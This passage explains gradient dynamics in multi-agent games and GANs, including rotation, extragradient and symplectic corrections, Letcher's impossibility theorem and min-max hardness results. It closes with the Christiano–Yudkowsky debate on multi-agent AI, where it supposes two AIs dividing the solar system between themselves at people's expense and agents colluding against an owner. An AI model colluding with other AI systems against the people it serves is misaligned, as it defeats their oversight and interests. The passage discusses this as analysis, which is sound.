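When naive learners all update at once, they move from θ to θ − αξ. Each agent's own move lowers its loss, but the other agents' moves may raise it by more, as happened to both agents in the effort example. In that example, the function a² + b² still fell at every step. If no function falls at every step, the agents may return to where they started, which is impossible when every step lowers the same function.

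### The game with losses xy and −xy

Suppose one agent chooses x and has the loss xy, while another chooses y and has the loss −xy. The slope of the first agent's loss in x is y, and the slope of the second's in y is −x, so the only critical point is x = y = 0, which is also the Nash equilibrium. Like the original GAN, the game is zero-sum and has no exact potential.

If both agents update simultaneously, then

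- new x = x − αy
- new y = y + αx

Squaring the two lines and adding them gives the new squared distance from the equilibrium:

(x − αy)² + (y + αx)² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²)

The terms −2αxy and +2αxy cancel. With α = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so over 100 steps the distance grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64.

The agents circle the equilibrium while drifting outwards. Each lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further from the equilibrium than it began. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 reduces the drift to about 3% per lap, but each lap then takes about 628 steps. With infinitely small steps, the agents would follow a circle.

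Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, compare this with alternating updates, where the second agent sees the first agent's new x before it moves. Each full round then leaves x² + y² − αxy exactly unchanged, so the agents stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium instead of spiralling out or converging. The average of their positions does converge to the equilibrium, but this is little help with neural networks, because averaging the successive networks of a GAN can produce a nonsensical model (*Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, 2025).

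### Looking one step ahead

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, makes the agents spiral inwards. Both agents take a trial step and work out their slopes at the trial position. They then go back and take the real step using those slopes. In the xy game, the trial position is (x − αy, y + αx), and the real step gives

- new x = x − α(y + αx) = (1 − α²)x − αy
- new y = y + α(x − αy) = (1 − α²)y + αx

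The cross terms cancel again when we square and add, which leaves

((1 − α²)² + α²)(x² + y²) = (1 − α² + α⁴)(x² + y²)

With α = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901, so 100 steps multiply the distance by 0.9901⁵⁰, or about 0.61.

Gidel and colleagues explain the method as a way to approximate an implicit step with little computation. An implicit step uses the slopes at the point where the step will end. In the xy game, it divides the squared distance by 1 + α², the same factor by which an ordinary step multiplies it. But finding the end point means solving a system of equations at every step, which is rarely practical for a neural network.

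Extragradient needs two gradient computations per step, but optimistic methods need only one because they reuse an old gradient for the look-ahead. In the usual form, the agents move against twice the current gradient, minus the previous one, which extrapolates the latest change in the gradient. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, trace the idea to Popov and note that others have rediscovered it several times.

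A stranger way to converge is to let some steps go backwards, the approach named in the title of *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*. In the xy game, a cycle of two steps is enough to see why this can work. In the first step, the second agent moves the wrong way, so the agents arrive at (x − αy, y − αx). In the next step, the first agent moves the wrong way instead. Working this through, all the cross terms cancel and the agents end at

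((1 − α²)x, (1 − α²)y)

The agents have moved straight towards the equilibrium. With α = 0.1, 100 steps multiply their distance from it by about 0.605, which brings them slightly closer than extragradient does. But at each step one of the agents moves in the direction that increases its own loss, which a selfish agent would have no reason to do.

### A GAN with two parameters

The same rotation appears in a very small GAN. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, call it the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the number 0, and the generator always outputs a single number θ. The discriminator gives any number x the score ψx, where a higher score means that x is more likely to be generated. The generator lowers, and the discriminator raises, the objective

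L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

With infinitely small steps, θ changes at the rate −f′(ψθ)ψ and ψ at the rate f′(ψθ)θ. The slope f′ is always positive, so the parameters move as in the xy game, but at a varying speed. The sum θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the parameters circle the equilibrium θ = ψ = 0.

Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator at ψ = 0. The discriminator raises ψ so that positive numbers look fake, which pushes the generator down towards 0. When the generator gets there, ψ is at its highest, so the generator overshoots into negative numbers. The discriminator then lowers ψ and eventually makes it negative, which pushes the generator back up. Even a generator that starts at 0 gets pushed away if ψ isn't also zero. The discriminator doesn't correct ψ at that point because it scores real and generated data alike whatever ψ is, so its gradient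 is zero.

In discrete steps, the Dirac-GAN behaves much like the xy game. Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous updates increase the distance from equilibrium at every learning rate, and find that alternating updates produce stable cycles. With infinitely small steps, the non-saturating loss pulls the networks towards equilibrium, but only very slowly. At a small distance r from equilibrium, r² falls at a rate of at most r⁴/4, so the pull weakens as the networks get closer.

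Penalising the discriminator's slope works better. Subtracting ½γψ² from the discriminator's objective makes θ² + ψ² fall at the rate 2γψ². This sum stops falling only for the instant when ψ passes through zero, so the networks spiral in to the equilibrium.

This matters for larger GANs because realistic images fill only a thin region of the space of all possible images. The discriminator has to match the data along that region, but Mescheder and colleagues argue that nothing pushes its slope towards zero in directions that lead out of it. They prove that GANs with suitable slope penalties still converge when training starts near the equilibrium. They also find that, on the Dirac-GAN, the popular Wasserstein GAN, which uses a different objective, fails to converge if the discriminator gets a fixed number of updates for each generator update.

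*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) uses a loss that compares each generated image with a real one. On the Dirac-GAN, this loss has the same gradients as the original GAN loss, so training also circles unless a penalty is added. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) uses control theory, the engineering discipline behind thermostats and autopilots, to turn the circling into an inward spiral.

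*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) uses a running average of the generator's past parameters, which many GAN developers already keep and release as the finished model. On the Dirac-GAN, this average circles closer to the equilibrium than the generator does, but it doesn't converge. Nowinowski and Krawiec therefore penalise the generator for moving away from the average, and prove that any positive penalty makes the Dirac-GAN converge from starting points near the equilibrium.

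### Two kinds of interaction

The xy game is purely rotational and the effort example is purely downhill, while most games mix the two. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, showed how to separate them. They start from the game's Jacobian J, a square table of how each entry of the simultaneous gradient changes with each parameter. Any such table splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part A:

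J = S + A, with S = ½(J + Jᵀ) and A = ½(J − Jᵀ)

Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. In the effort example, J has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), so it is symmetric. In the xy game, J has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so it is antisymmetric.

If A is zero everywhere, the game has an exact potential and the agents descend it together. If S is zero everywhere, Balduzzi and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations that describe frictionless motion in physics. If the agents take infinitely small steps in such a game, ½‖ξ‖² stays constant, as energy does in frictionless motion. In the xy game this quantity is ½(x² + y²), which is why the agents stay on a circle.

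Not every zero-sum game is Hamiltonian. The game with losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²) is zero-sum, but it has the potential x² − y², so its gradient dynamics have no rotation.

Now add a little curvature to the xy game:

- L₁ = ½εx² + xy
- L₂ = ½εy² − xy

The Jacobian has rows (ε, 1) and (−1, ε). Its symmetric part pulls the agents towards the equilibrium with strength ε, and its antisymmetric part rotates them around it with strength 1. A simultaneous step with learning rate α multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − αε)² + α², which is below 1 only if α is below 2ε/(1 + ε²). For ε = 0.01, this limit is about 0.02, whereas any learning rate below 200 would work without the xy terms. Rotation can therefore force the agents to learn extremely slowly even when it doesn't prevent convergence.

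The effort example has no rotation, but its agents still reach a bad outcome. Removing rotation lets agents with different goals converge, but it does not ensure that they converge to a good compromise.

Sometimes naive learning does leave a poor equilibrium. *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, which extends the 2018 work, gives two agents the same loss, xy, where one agent controls x and the other controls y. The point x = y = 0 is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can lower the loss alone while the other's number is zero. But with α = 0.1, agents that start at (0.1, −0.1) move to (0.11, −0.11) and keep moving outwards, and their shared loss keeps falling.

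### A correction for rotation

Symplectic gradient adjustment, the method that Balduzzi and colleagues built on this split, adds a term to the simultaneous gradient:

ξ + λAᵀξ

The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Where there is no rotation, A is zero and the agents simply follow ξ. In the xy game, ξ is (y, −x) and Aᵀξ is (x, y), which points directly away from the equilibrium. Agents move against the adjusted gradient, so the extra term pulls them inwards. Each step multiplies the squared distance by

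(1 − αλ)² + α²

With λ = α, this is the extragradient update. With λ = 1 and α = 0.1, the factor is 0.82, and 100 steps shrink the distance to about 1/20,000 of its initial value.

An older method, consensus optimisation, uses all of Jᵀ in place of Aᵀ and so descends ½‖ξ‖² as well as the losses. This also corrects the rotation, but it can drive agents to the wrong kind of critical point. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* gives an example in which two agents share the loss −½κ(x² + y²), whose only critical point is its maximum. Consensus optimisation moves towards that maximum if λ is greater than 1/κ, while the symplectic adjustment is zero, so the agents move away by ordinary descent. In a game with rotation, however, the symplectic adjustment can draw agents towards an unstable point if λ is positive. The symplectic method therefore includes a test for choosing the sign of λ.

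Agents that follow the adjusted gradient no longer act purely in their own interest. In the xy game at x = 1, y = −0.5 with λ = 1, the first agent's slope is −0.5, so it would lower its loss by raising x. The adjusted slope is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the agent lowers x instead. With α = 0.1, x falls to 0.95, and the agent's loss rises from −0.5 to −0.475 if y does not change. The correction guarantees only that the combined step has a positive dot product with ξ, so an agent's part of the step may go against its own interest.

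The correction also uses information about both agents' losses. A designer who trains both networks of a GAN has that information and can apply the correction to both. Competing firms or independent users would have to share it and then trust each other to follow a rule that sometimes hurts them. The method resembles a single optimiser in that it is easiest to use when one party controls both agents, but it is designed to find an equilibrium of the game rather than a Pareto optimal compromise.

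### Letcher's impossibility theorem

Each of these corrections works on some games, but Letcher asked whether any algorithm could have a guarantee for games in general, like the one gradient descent has for a single loss. The theorem depends on four definitions.

A strict maximum of a game is a critical point where the symmetric part of the Jacobian is negative definite. Each agent's loss is then at a local peak with respect to its own parameters, so the agent can lower its loss by changing them slightly in any direction.

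An algorithm is reasonable if it stops only at critical points and, with suitable settings, has zero probability of converging to a strict maximum from a random start. This condition is weak and doesn't require the agents to be selfish.

An algorithm is global if, with suitable settings, its parameters stay bounded and converge in every game that is coercive, analytic and nondegenerate. A game is coercive if every agent's loss grows without limit as the parameters do, and nondegenerate if J is invertible at the critical points.

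A market is a game in which each agent's loss consists of a private term, which depends only on the agent's own parameters, and pairwise zero-sum interactions with other agents. Zero-sum GANs are an example. Letcher restricts the theorem to markets because general games can produce any continuous motion, so nobody should expect a guarantee for all games.

The theorem says that no algorithm is both reasonable and global, even for markets with two agents. Letcher proves it by constructing a game:

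- L₁ = x⁶/6 − x²/2 + xy + g
- L₂ = y⁶/6 − y²/2 − xy − g
- g = ¼(y⁴/(1 + x²) − x⁴/(1 + y²))

The sixth powers and g make both losses grow in every direction, so the game is coercive. Near the origin, the main terms are −x²/2 + xy and −y²/2 − xy, so the origin is a strict maximum. Letcher proves that the game has no other critical point. An algorithm can therefore do only four things:

1. It diverges, and both losses grow without limit. It is not global.
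2. It converges to the strict maximum. It is not reasonable.
3. It converges to a point that is not critical, where some agent could still improve. It is not reasonable.
4. It stays bounded without converging, which Letcher calls cycling. It is not global.

Letcher ran existing methods, including the extragradient method, an optimistic method and symplectic gradient adjustment, on this game 1,000 times with a learning rate of 0.01, and every run cycled.

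This can't happen with a single coercive loss, because a continuous loss that rises in every direction has a lowest point. The gradient there is zero and the point isn't a strict maximum, so a reasonable algorithm always has an acceptable place to stop. In a game, each loss also has a lowest point, but these points may be different. At the lowest point of L₁, the second agent may still be able to reduce L₂ by changing its own parameters.

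A single optimiser would have no trouble with the same two losses. The interactions cancel in L₁ + L₂, leaving

x⁶/6 − x²/2 + y⁶/6 − y²/2

This is lowest where x and y are each 1 or −1. At (1, 1), for example, the losses are about 0.67 and −1.33. This compromise is easy to compute, but two naive learners that start there will leave immediately, as the first lowers x and the second raises y.

A second game of Letcher's is zero-sum, and it shows how the agents get trapped:

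L₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 = −L₂

With infinitely small steps, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴)

This is positive within a distance of 1 from the origin, except at the origin, and negative beyond a distance of √2. Agents that start near the origin move out and agents that start far away move in, so all of them end up in the ring between these two distances. The ring contains no critical point, so they can't stop there. Letcher proves that all the methods in the set almost surely stay bounded and fail to converge in this game if their step sizes are small enough.

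The existence of a good equilibrium doesn't guarantee that agents will reach it either. Letcher changes the first game in a small region around the origin, turning the strict maximum into a strict minimum without changing the dynamics outside the region. Agents that start outside can still cycle as before. Letcher can make the probability of reaching the minimum arbitrarily low by shrinking the region.

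### Cycles that attract

Hsieh and colleagues independently reached a related conclusion for methods that use noisy gradients and gradually smaller steps. Most training uses noisy gradients because each one is computed from a small batch of data. They call a set of points a spurious attractor if it attracts the agents but contains no critical point.

One of their examples is almost the xy game. The first agent lowers, and the second raises,

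xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴)

Without the second term, infinitely small steps keep x² + y² constant. With it, x² + y² changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). Over one lap of a circle of radius r, the average of y² is r²/2 and the average of y⁴ is 3r⁴/8. These averages are equal when r² = 4/3. The agents drift towards the circle with this radius from both sides, so for small ε there is an attracting cycle close to it.

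The extragradient method, which solves the exact xy game, gets trapped here. Its inward pull is proportional to the step size, so as the steps shrink, the pull eventually becomes weaker than the outward push from even a very small ε. Hsieh and colleagues also simulated several versions of Adam and similar optimisers, which are standard for training neural networks, and these failed on this game too. They conclude that the exact xy game may be a misleading test for GAN training methods.

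In another example, the game has a good, stable equilibrium, but an unstable cycle surrounds it. Agents that start outside this cycle are repelled by it and end up on a second, attracting cycle further out. *Escaping limit cycles* (2023) studies a game like this in which the equilibrium is a global Nash equilibrium. It proposes a method that is guaranteed to converge if the downhill direction never points away from the equilibrium by more than, roughly, a limited amount. This doesn't contradict Letcher's theorem, because the guarantee covers only games that meet that condition.

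### Whether practical GANs escape

Letcher left open whether such cycles arise in the large games that practitioners care about, such as GANs, where good minima with wide basins of attraction might prevent them. Hsieh and colleagues cautioned that their examples were not meant to identify the main cause of failed GAN training.

*Exploring the Precise Dynamics of Single-Layer GAN Models* (2024) describes an earlier analysis of single-layer GANs with very many dimensions. In that analysis, whether the GAN converges, oscillates or collapses to a narrow range of outputs depends on the learning rates relative to the noise in the data, so having many dimensions is not enough to prevent oscillation.

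*Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) extends this model. The generator is linear and has to find a few important directions hidden in high-dimensional noise. As the number of dimensions grows, a few summary measures of the training follow deterministic equations, from which Bond and Doğan derive exact conditions for stable recovery of those directions. The generator never learns a signal that is too weak, but the correct solution can become unstable if the signal is too strong or if the generator assumes less variation than the data have.

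Bond and Doğan present these mechanisms as hypotheses for deeper networks, not as established facts about modern GANs. The local convergence proofs for penalised GANs don't settle Letcher's question either, since they apply only to training that starts near an equilibrium. *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (2025) describes limit cycles and other failures to converge as common in GAN training.

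### Rules beyond gradient descent

Some obstacles don't depend on gradients. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a zero-sum game in which two agents each choose three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff is only quadratic. The points where neither agent has a first-order improvement form a closed loop of six edges, plus one isolated point.

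No continuous, deterministic learning rule can keep agents in place once they reach any of these points and also stably draw them towards the set from every other starting position. The starting positions form a solid box and the points in the set form a loop, so the rule would have to press the box onto the loop while holding the loop still. This is impossible without tearing the box, because the loop has a hole and the box doesn't. The result applies to simultaneous, extragradient, optimistic and momentum methods, and it still holds if the game changes slightly. It doesn't cover rules that are random or discontinuous, or that are designed to reach only one chosen equilibrium.

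In theory, agents can reach a Nash equilibrium by all aiming for the same one. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes a rule that picks one equilibrium and moves every agent straight towards it. The distance to that equilibrium falls at every step, which provides the measure of progress that naive learners lack. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule would take the players directly to mutual defection. However, somebody must know an equilibrium before learning starts, and Biggar and colleagues show that computing a single step of the rule is as hard as finding the equilibrium.

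## Theory: how hard it is to compute an equilibrium

Naive learners can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Better methods might find it quickly in some games, but there is now strong evidence that no method can do so in every game between two opposed agents with general losses. Trading off several losses with a single optimiser is much easier.

### The cost for a single optimiser

Training rarely reaches a point where the gradient is exactly zero, so theorists count the steps needed to bring its length down to some small number ε. With one loss and a learning rate of 1/K, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2K), which is more than ε²/(2K) while the gradient is longer than ε. A loss that starts Δ above its lowest value can fall by that much at most 2KΔ/ε² times, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. With K = Δ = 1, the limit is 200 steps for ε = 0.1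 and 20,000 for ε = 0.01.

Reaching a Pareto stationary point takes about the same number of steps. The usual measure of distance from one is the length of the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which MGDA computes. Sampaio (2025), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, proves that reducing this length to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² steps in the worst case, and that this many are enough. Gradient descent on any fixed weighted average of the losses is fast enough, because its gradient is one of the weighted averages, and the shortest one can't be longer.

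Mapping out all the compromises takes more computation. *Worst-Case Complexity of High-Order Algorithms for Pareto-Front Reconstruction* (Cristofari, De Santis and colleagues, 2025) studies algorithms that keep a whole set of candidate points. For the version that uses only gradients, the bound on the number of iterations needed to make every point in the set Pareto stationary to within a tolerance ε grows like 1/ε²ᵐ, where m is the number of losses. With three losses and ε = 0.1, that is a million iterations instead of a hundred, ignoring constants. This is an upper bound for one family of algorithms, and others may need fewer.

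### A search whose answer must exist

Now let one agent choose x to lower a function f while another chooses y to raise it, with each agent keeping its numbers between 0 and 1. Some pair (x, y) then leaves neither agent with a first-order improvement. To see why, consider a rule that moves every pair by one gradient step for each agent, stopping at the boundary if a step would cross it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous rule that maps a solid box into itself leaves some point where it was. At that point, neither agent has a first-order improvement, but the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

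Finding the end of a conga line in an enormous hall is the same kind of problem. Each dancer has at most one person in front and at most one behind. We know one dancer at the back of a line and want to find the front of that line or either end of another. The known line must have a front, because it can't loop back on itself without putting a second person behind somebody. But each dancer can only tell us who is directly in front and behind. If the dancers' names are strings of 100 binary digits, there may be about 10³⁰ dancers, and questioning a billion per second could take 40 trillion years.

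PPAD is the class of search problems that we can efficiently convert into this one. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in the class efficiently converts into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum game is PPAD-complete. Nobody has found an efficient method for any PPAD-complete problem, and an efficient method for one would give an efficient method for all of them.

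CLS is a subclass of PPAD. A PPAD problem can be stated as finding another end of a line in a very large graph, given one end to start from. In CLS, every node also has a number, and the numbers rise along each line, so a search algorithm can measure its progress, though the line may still be very long. Minimising a single loss has a similar structure because the loss measures progress, and finding a point where gradient descent stops is CLS-complete.

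This doesn't contradict the 1/ε² result. Gradient descent is practical for two decimal places of accuracy, but fifty places would take around 10¹⁰⁰ steps. The CLS result is evidence against methods whose running time grows only with the number of digits (log(1/ε)). Most results for opposed agents are stronger, since they apply even when 1/ε grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

A query bound counts how many points a method has to inspect, where each inspection reveals the value of f and its slopes at that point. It ignores the computation between inspections. Unlike a PPAD-hardness result, it needs no unproven assumption about PPAD. However, it covers only methods that treat f as a black box, as gradient descent does, while PPAD-hardness also covers methods that read the formula for f.

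### Why conflict can hide the answer

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, explain the difference by following a path of moves in which the agents take turns to improve. Suppose f always lies between 0 and 1 and every move changes it by 0.01. If both agents want to lower f, the path has at most 100 moves. If one lowers it and the other raises it, two moves can bring f back to its old value. The path can then be extremely long or form a loop, and the agents can't tell from the value of f how far along it they are.

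The hardness results all concern two agents with opposite objectives. In the table, d is the number of variables.

| Date | Where the agents may move | Function f | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | a region where one agent's choice can restrict the other's | smooth | 1/ε polynomial in d | PPAD-complete, exponentially many queries |
| February 2026 | a separate box for each agent | smooth | 1/ε polynomial in d | PPAD-hard |
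| May 2026 | a separate box for each agent | smooth | 1/ε polynomial in d | exponentially many queries |
| June 2026 | a separate box for each agent | quadratic | 1/ε polynomial in d | PPAD-hard |
| October 2026 | one number between 0 and 1 for each agent | smooth | cost polynomial in log(1/ε) | CLS-hard, at least about 1/√ε queries |

The 2026 results are about finding a point where neither agent has a first-order improvement larger than ε, or where a gradient step by both agents barely moves them. Daskalakis and colleagues look for a point where neither agent can gain ε by moving a short distance δ, and prove that this is computationally equivalent to finding a point of the earlier kind if δ is small enough.

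These conditions are weak. For example, suppose two agents pick numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and the first wants f = (x − y)² to be low while the second wants it to be high. No Nash equilibrium has each agent picking a single number, because the first agent always wants to close the gap and the second always wants to widen it. But every point with x = y passes the first-order test, since both slopes are zero there, even though y is the second agent's worst choice. Daskalakis and colleagues show that when the distance δ is large, even deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard.

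### From shared constraints to separate ones

The 2020 proof depends on the shared region, which forces x and y to stay close together. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) proves PPAD-hardness with constraints of this type even for bilinear functions, the family that includes xy. Bilinear games are easy to solve when x and y each range over a separate box. The 2020 result therefore had few implications for GANs, where the discriminator's parameters don't restrict which parameters the generator may use.

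Hardness for separate constraints took longer to prove because the standard technique for general-sum games fails when the agents' objectives are opposite. The technique has the agents choose points x and y. One agent's loss is the distance from y to x, and the other's is the distance from x to F(y), where F is a map whose fixed points are hard to find. At equilibrium y = x and x = F(y), so y is a fixed point of F. With opposite objectives, if one agent gains by matching the other's point, the other gains by moving away.

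Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, found a way round this. They start from a PPAD-hard logic puzzle and encode each 1 or 0 as a large or small distance between the two agents' numbers. At any solution of the game, either every gate of the puzzle works correctly, which solves the puzzle, or some gate fails and the agents' numbers at that gate solve another PPAD-hard problem built into it. In both cases, solving the game also solves a PPAD-hard problem.

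Their proof did not rule out a method that inspects few points but computes for a very long time in between. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, May 2026) ruled this out by building a black-box component into the puzzle. The new bound applies to every method that works from values and slopes, including extragradient and optimistic methods.

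### Quadratic functions and teams

In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic f with no squares and with each variable in at most three terms. The hardness therefore does not depend on the complicated functions used in the earlier proofs. The problem is easy for linear f, so quadratics are the simplest polynomials for which it could be hard. Minimising a single quadratic over a box is also hard (CLS-hard), but only at exponentially fine accuracy.

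No exponential lower bound on the number of queries is possible here, because the gradient of a quadratic in d variables is linear and d + 1 well-chosen gradient queries determine it everywhere. A method can learn everything about the game from so few queries and still have no efficient way to find its equilibrium.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, proved the quadratic result independently and drew out what it means for teams. The members of a team have the same objective, but each controls only its own actions. The difficulty depends on the number of players on each side:

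- One against one: linear programming finds an equilibrium efficiently.
- Two or more against one: CLS-complete, at exponentially fine accuracy.
- Two or more against two or more: PPAD-complete, even when 1/ε is only polynomial in the size of the game.

If the two members of each team could choose their actions jointly, a two-against-two game would become an ordinary two-player game that linear programming can solve. Dividing control among agents can therefore make a problem much harder, even when those agents have the same objective.

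### Two variables

When each agent chooses only one number, checking a fine enough grid always finds an equilibrium to within an error of ε, but the number of grid points grows like 1/ε². In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) asked whether a method could do this in a number of steps polynomial in log(1/ε). Bisection is this fast at finding a zero of a function of one variable, since 20 halvings narrow the answer to about one part in a million.

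They prove that any deterministic black-box method needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries, or about 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶, ignoring constants. A method that can read the formula for f is still unlikely to run in polynomial time, because the problem is CLS-hard. It is not known whether the problem is PPAD-hard with so few variables.

### What the results imply for GANs

Computational hardness is more loosely connected to the difficulty of training GANs than Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest when they call it a fundamental reason. Simultaneous learners spiral away even from the equilibrium of the xy game, which is trivial to compute, so instability isn't a sign of hardness. GANs also often learn to produce realistic images, even though solving games of this general type is hard in the worst case.

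One reason may be that the hard games are unlike any that people train. In Bernasconi and Castiglioni's construction, each agent has at least 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) variables, even if we set the other quantities in the formula to 1. That is millions of times as many as in a network with a trillion parameters. The accuracy ε is then 2⁻¹⁴⁰ (about 7 × 10⁻⁴³). These constants don't matter for a theorem about how the amount of computation grows, and a tighter proof might improve them. But the theorem doesn't show that games of practical size are hard at practical accuracy. Bernasconi and Castiglioni leave open whether the problem stays hard when everything except the number of variables is constant.

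The query bound has a similar limitation. Bernasconi and colleagues use "exponential" for anything that grows at least as fast as 2 to the power dᶜ, up to a constant in the exponent, for some fixed c above zero. For a billion variables, 2 to the power dᶜ would be only about 250 if c were 0.1.

Real losses may also have structure that makes the problem easier. The best-understood case is when f is concave in y, so that any local maximum the second agent finds is also a global one. The second agent's best reply to any x is then easy to compute, and the first agent can descend a single function, Φ(x), the value of f after that reply. Φ also provides a measure of progress, which is usually missing when the agents' objectives conflict.

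*Optimal Deterministic First-Order Oracle Complexity for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Pan, Zheng and Li, 2026) works out exactly how many queries deterministic gradient methods need in this case, as a function of ε, when y has a bounded range. The number grows like 1/ε²·⁵ if the target is a point where neither agent has a first-order improvement larger than ε. It grows like 1/ε³ if the target is instead a nearly stationary point of Φ, which the paper smooths because it can have kinks. At ε = 0.01, again ignoring constants, that is 100,000 and 1,000,000 queries, compared with 10,000 for a single loss.

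The original GAN game is an easy convex-concave game if we describe it by the discriminator's outputs and the generator's probability distribution, because log D and log(1 − D) are both concave in D and V is linear in the generator's distribution. But training adjusts the network parameters, and V is generally neither convex nor concave in those. Very flexible networks may behave somewhat like the easy game, but this is only a conjecture.

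*Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) gives a method that doesn't need concavity. The method measures how much the second agent could gain from a nearby move, minus a penalty for distance, and adds a large multiple of this gain to f. Ordinary gradient descent then lowers the total over x and y together. Under certain conditions, it finds a point where both agents' slopes are nearly zero, with computation that grows as about 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This turns the game back into a problem with one loss and one optimiser, but as with (x − y)², the second agent may end up at its own worst choice.

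The main condition holds if f curves in every direction of y wherever the second agent's slopes are zero. Many discriminators don't have this property. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it leaves the network's output the same, so the loss is flat in that direction. A weaker form of the condition might still hold, but nobody has shown that practical GANs satisfy it.

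Finally, a GAN can be useful without being near an equilibrium. In the Dirac-GAN, the circling generator produces exactly the right number twice on every lap. A designer who stopped training at one of those moments would have a perfect generator, even though the run would count as a failure under the hardness theorems because it didn't end near an equilibrium. Only measurements on larger GANs can establish how often they succeed in this way.

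## Theory: when agents with different goals can be expected to cooperate

Even a method that always found an equilibrium might not lead the agents to cooperate, because the iterated prisoner's dilemma has both cooperative and uncooperative equilibria. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote the Arbital essay on heterogeneous objectives mainly to defend systems whose parts have different goals, and partly to work out which kind of equilibrium to expect.

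Christiano holds that a system of agents with different objectives need not have an overall goal that anyone can write down. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, real networks fall short of the ideal equilibrium. The best description Christiano can give of their behaviour is that the generator produces samples the discriminator can't distinguish from the training data, which only restates the rules of the game. Another example is a self-driving car, where vision, control and route planning each have their own objective and nobody has defined good driving precisely. Designers build systems this way because they often can't turn what they want into feedback that a learner can train on.

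### One mind or many

Christiano was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, who had warned that people who can't reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can do it with several. Yudkowsky's argument appears in a mailing-list message, *Re: One or more AIs??* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which reproduces a letter to the engineer Eric Drexler. Suppose one AI's only goal is to make paperclips, another's is to make staples, and they are about equally powerful. Fighting would harm both, so they might divide the solar system between them, including whatever people were using. To the people, this would look much like a single AI with both goals. If people could make a threat that forced two AIs to include them in the deal, the same threat should work against one.

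Yudkowsky argues that one well-built system can be at least as reliable as several separate minds, even though engineers often prefer independent systems because they rarely all fail at once. In his example, a runner carrying a message depends on three organs, each with a 10% chance of failing, and any failure stops the runner. One runner gets through with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and at least one of two runners gets through with probability 93%. Merging the two into one runner with a spare of each organ would raise the probability to 0.99³, or 97%.

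The argument from redundancy is a good one about accidental failures, but a GAN has two networks because its training depends on the conflict between them. The argument about paperclips and staples is more relevant because it concerns agents that could gain by ending their conflict. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) extends it to any sufficiently intelligent agents, which "can probably behave as a single agent" once they can reason about each other's code.

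### Stealing cookies

Christiano tests the idea on a small game. Each day, each of two agents has a chance to steal a cookie, which is worth 1 to the thief. The other agent can intervene, and then the thief gets −2 and the agent who intervened gets 1. If both try to steal, their payoffs are:

| | Second lets it go | Second intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **First lets it go** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **First intervenes** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

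Choosing whether to intervene is a prisoner's dilemma, because an agent gains 1 by intervening whatever the other does. But the agents can also leave the cookies alone and get 0. If they meet only once, each expects the other to intervene, so neither steals. A single optimiser that maximised the sum of their payoffs would have both agents steal and neither intervene. The owner of the cookies needs the agents not to cooperate in this way.

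The good behaviour depends on several assumptions. For example, if each agent can credibly commit to intervening only if the other does, both can steal safely. These commitments are also consistent with both agents intervening, so the agents still need some way to reach the outcome they prefer, in which neither intervenes.

### Repeated meetings

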